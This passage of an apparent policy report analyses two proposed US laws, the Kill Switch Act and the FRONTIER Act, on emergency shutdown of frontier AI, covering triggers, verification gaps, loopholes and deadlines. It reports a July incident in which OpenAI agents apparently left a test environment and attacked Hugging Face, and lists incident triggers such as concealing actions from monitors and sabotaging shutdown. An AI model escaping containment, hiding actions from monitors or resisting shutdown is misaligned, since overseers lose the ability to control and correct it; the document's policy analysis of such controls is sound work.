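Neither bill seems close to becoming law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and that he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the other bill pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined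 package could be ready for a floor vote in December. If the bills don't pass before the Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Broadly, only the Kill Switch Act requires a shutdown capability, along with a check on compliance, and only the FRONTIER Act allows training to be suspended. The texts of the two bills support this summary with some important qualifications.

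#### What the Kill Switch Act could stop

The bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran would make the Department of Homeland Security require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as requiring an ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Under the bill's text, however, the department must only consider whether to require throttling, as one of several graduated measures. That measure, which would throttle the compute allocated to a system, is the closest the bill comes to mentioning training.

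An emergency order is less restricted. The secretary may order "proportionate" action, which "may include" any of the four listed actions. The department's lawyers could argue that the list is not exhaustive and that halting a training run would be proportionate. The developer's lawyers would reply that the bill covers systems already developed, so a model in its first training run falls outside it.

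An order to stop inference could probably halt reinforcement learning on a model that had already passed the bill's cost threshold, because rollouts are inference. It would have much less effect on pre-training, which involves almost no inference.

Once a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the bill requires the department to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. A company that never confirmed would face penalties and perhaps a subpoena, but the bill does not require an inspection of its servers.

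A later clause weakens the capability requirement further by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This exemption makes sense for paperwork, but a shutdown capability is only useful if it works on the first attempt. Under the clause, a developer could discover during an emergency that its switch did not work, fix it four weeks later and owe nothing for the defect.

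#### What the FRONTIER Act could stop

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. An order would also cover models made by modifying the original, including by reinforcement learning, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by resuming from a checkpoint under a new name. The order would bind affiliates and anyone else who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer. A cloud company that kept supplying the accelerators might be bound too.

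The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no duty to maintain a shutdown capability. However, the bill would require large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for those plans. The Under Secretary could perhaps use these requirements to mandate a tested shutdown procedure. Wilful violation of an order would carry up to ten years in prison.

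The bill's section on emergency orders contains no procedure for checking whether a developer has complied. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have a licensed outside verifier with access to their records, who might notice if a run had continued despite an order. Smaller developers would have no verifier.

The definition of a frontier model also creates a timing problem because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A run on the 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example would take about 29 days to reach that total, and a developer could argue that until then the secretary had no frontier model to suspend. The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover a run from the start. They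 could remove the doubt by referring to the planned size of the run.

The two bills would also conflict if both passed as introduced. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials, including the president, restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the act itself or under another law that expressly refers to its emergency section. The Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section.

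### What evidence would justify an order

The text of the Kill Switch Act allows an order only after a covered incident has occurred, but the incident need not have harmed anyone. An incident qualifies if a system concealed an action from a monitor, sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. An unintended act that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage also qualifies. News accounts describe the trigger differently. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* refers to a deployed model that causes catastrophic harm, while The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* refers to any system judged capable of it.

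The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before an incident occurs, but only for a much larger danger. The secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident would also have to involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

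The July attack on Hugging Face might not have met either standard. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that occurs within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test. The red-teaming exclusion might not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have needed to show that the agents threatened far more damage than they had caused.

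The Kill Switch Act probably covers more than systems offered to third parties, although Broadband Breakfast also describes it as limited to those. Under the text, a company must offer a covered system to others before the capability requirement applies, but the requirement then extends to any covered system the company has. An unreleased model can qualify by its training cost alone.

Under the bills, the government could also be slow to learn of a danger. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act would give a verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet 88 hours before they ran their first command at Hugging Face. If a verifier had recognised the danger as soon as the agents reached the internet, but taken the full 72 hours to refer it, the secretary would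 have had 16 hours to act before that command.

### A company that trains a large model and sells nothing

Suppose a company with no products, customers or affiliates carries out the 145-day training run from the earlier example, which costs about $700 million in accelerator time.

The Kill Switch Act would not cover the run. The run passes the $100 million cost test after about three weeks, but the Act covers a company only if it also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would therefore have no duty to build a switch, and the department could not order it to stop the run. The bill requires the department to update its definitions every year and to consider companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in national security. A future rule might therefore cover such a company, though it would probably face a court challenge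 for dropping tests that Congress had written into the statute.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would count as a frontier developer because that category has no revenue test. The secretary could suspend its run, though the doubt about the first 29 days remains. The definition also requires that a model be "made available or used" in commerce, and the company could argue that a model nobody uses yet does not meet it. That argument seems weak because the bill expressly covers development.

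However, the company would be exempt from the duties that might make an order work. Only companies with revenue above $50 million must publish a safety framework, and the outside verifier is required only at $5 billion, so the company might receive an order without ever having planned how to stop. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but the government would depend on the company's own reports to learn of a danger.

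Under the July bills, models get the least supervision when no public product draws attention to them. A company can train a dangerous model for months before earning anything from it, so a threshold based on computing or spending would suit an emergency shutdown law better than one based on sales.

### Who should control the switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants companies to control the kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. As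 Kennedy describes it, the bill applies to companies that sell models, so a company that only trained one would presumably not be covered by this bill either.

The argument for company control is that the developer sees the alerts, knows which servers belong to the run and can cancel the job in about half a minute. A secretary who has to consult two other officials, as the Kill Switch Act requires, will take longer.

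The case for letting the government order a stop rests on incentives. RAND's Michael Vermeer warned that a company may never use its switch if it isn't liable for the harm of not acting. The July bills would change that incentive by penalizing companies that defy an order. The penalty would be up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act or $10 million under the FRONTIER Act, compared with the example cluster's cost of $4.8 million a day.

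Company and government shutdown powers suit different emergencies. If AI agents are attacking other computers, the company has to act on its own, because the damage will be done before an official can sign an order. If the company wants to keep training a model that the government considers too dangerous, company control fails, but a government order is fast enough, because a day's delay in giving it adds less than 1% to the run.

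### Harm to bystanders

Paul objected that a broad mandate would affect systems throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act can reply that it includes graduated measures, such as moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

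This objection is strong for deployed products but weak for training runs. Stopping a model that hospitals use could hurt patients within hours, but nobody outside the company depends on a half-finished model. The developer bears the direct loss and can resume from a checkpoint if the order turns out to be a mistake. A cautious legislature might therefore begin with a power to stop training and add deployed models later, which is roughly the opposite of what the Kill Switch Act does.

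### Abuse of the power

The Trump administration would decide when to use the switch, which The Next Web describes as the bill's catch. An official could use it to punish a company or favour a competitor. Critics can cite the Fable 5 withdrawal, for which the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to Perez. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

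The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that standard. Its provisional orders expire after 45 days and its final orders after 90 unless the secretary makes a new finding. Each order must state its basis and what would end it. The developer can request a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order. A Kill Switch Act order has no expiry date, but the company can petition the department within 48 hours and ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

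Safeguards against abuse of stop orders must still allow a run to be stopped quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. An unfounded order that idled the example cluster for the full 45 days could cost its owner $216 million in accelerator time before any ordinary court review. A first order lasting seven days would be long enough to stop a run and examine the evidence, and would limit that loss to about $34 million.

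States might also act if the federal government does not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar them from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include maintaining a shutdown capability, so a state could apparently still require one, though probably without SB 1047's annual audit. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but no bill text had followed a week later.

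### Whether a statute should set a time in minutes

No instrument in the table sets a maximum shutdown time. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but the Act sets no deadline for the stop itself. The FRONTIER Act leaves the timeline to be set in each order. An official who doesn't know the cluster might choose a deadline too short for the developer to meet or too long to be useful.

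Different readers could take "promptly" to mean anything from 31 seconds to a week. A fixed time limit would give developers a target to design for and inspectors a standard to test against. It would also force developers to find out how long their shutdowns take, since none appears to have published the results of a full-scale drill.

A single statutory time limit would not suit every hazard. Ten minutes is fast enough when the hazard is a model's growing ability, but far too slow when agents are attacking other computers. A strict limit could also push developers towards cutting the power when a gentler stop would be safer for the grid. Hardware changes faster than statutes, so a limit that was demanding in 2026 might be trivial to meet in 2030.

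Railroad safety law offers a model for AI shutdown rules. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". The law specified what the brakes had to achieve but set no stopping distance. An AI statute could require a tested maximum shutdown time and leave the figures to a regulator, which could revise them each year. The Kill Switch Act already provides for annual rules and for voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

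The regulator would need to set at least two time limits, perhaps seconds for cutting agents' outside connections and minutes for stopping every accelerator. It would also have to define when the clock starts. If it starts when a technician types the command, a company could meet a one-minute limit after spending five hours deciding. Starting the clock when the order reaches the company would count that delay, and the regulator could check compliance by sending an unannounced test order.
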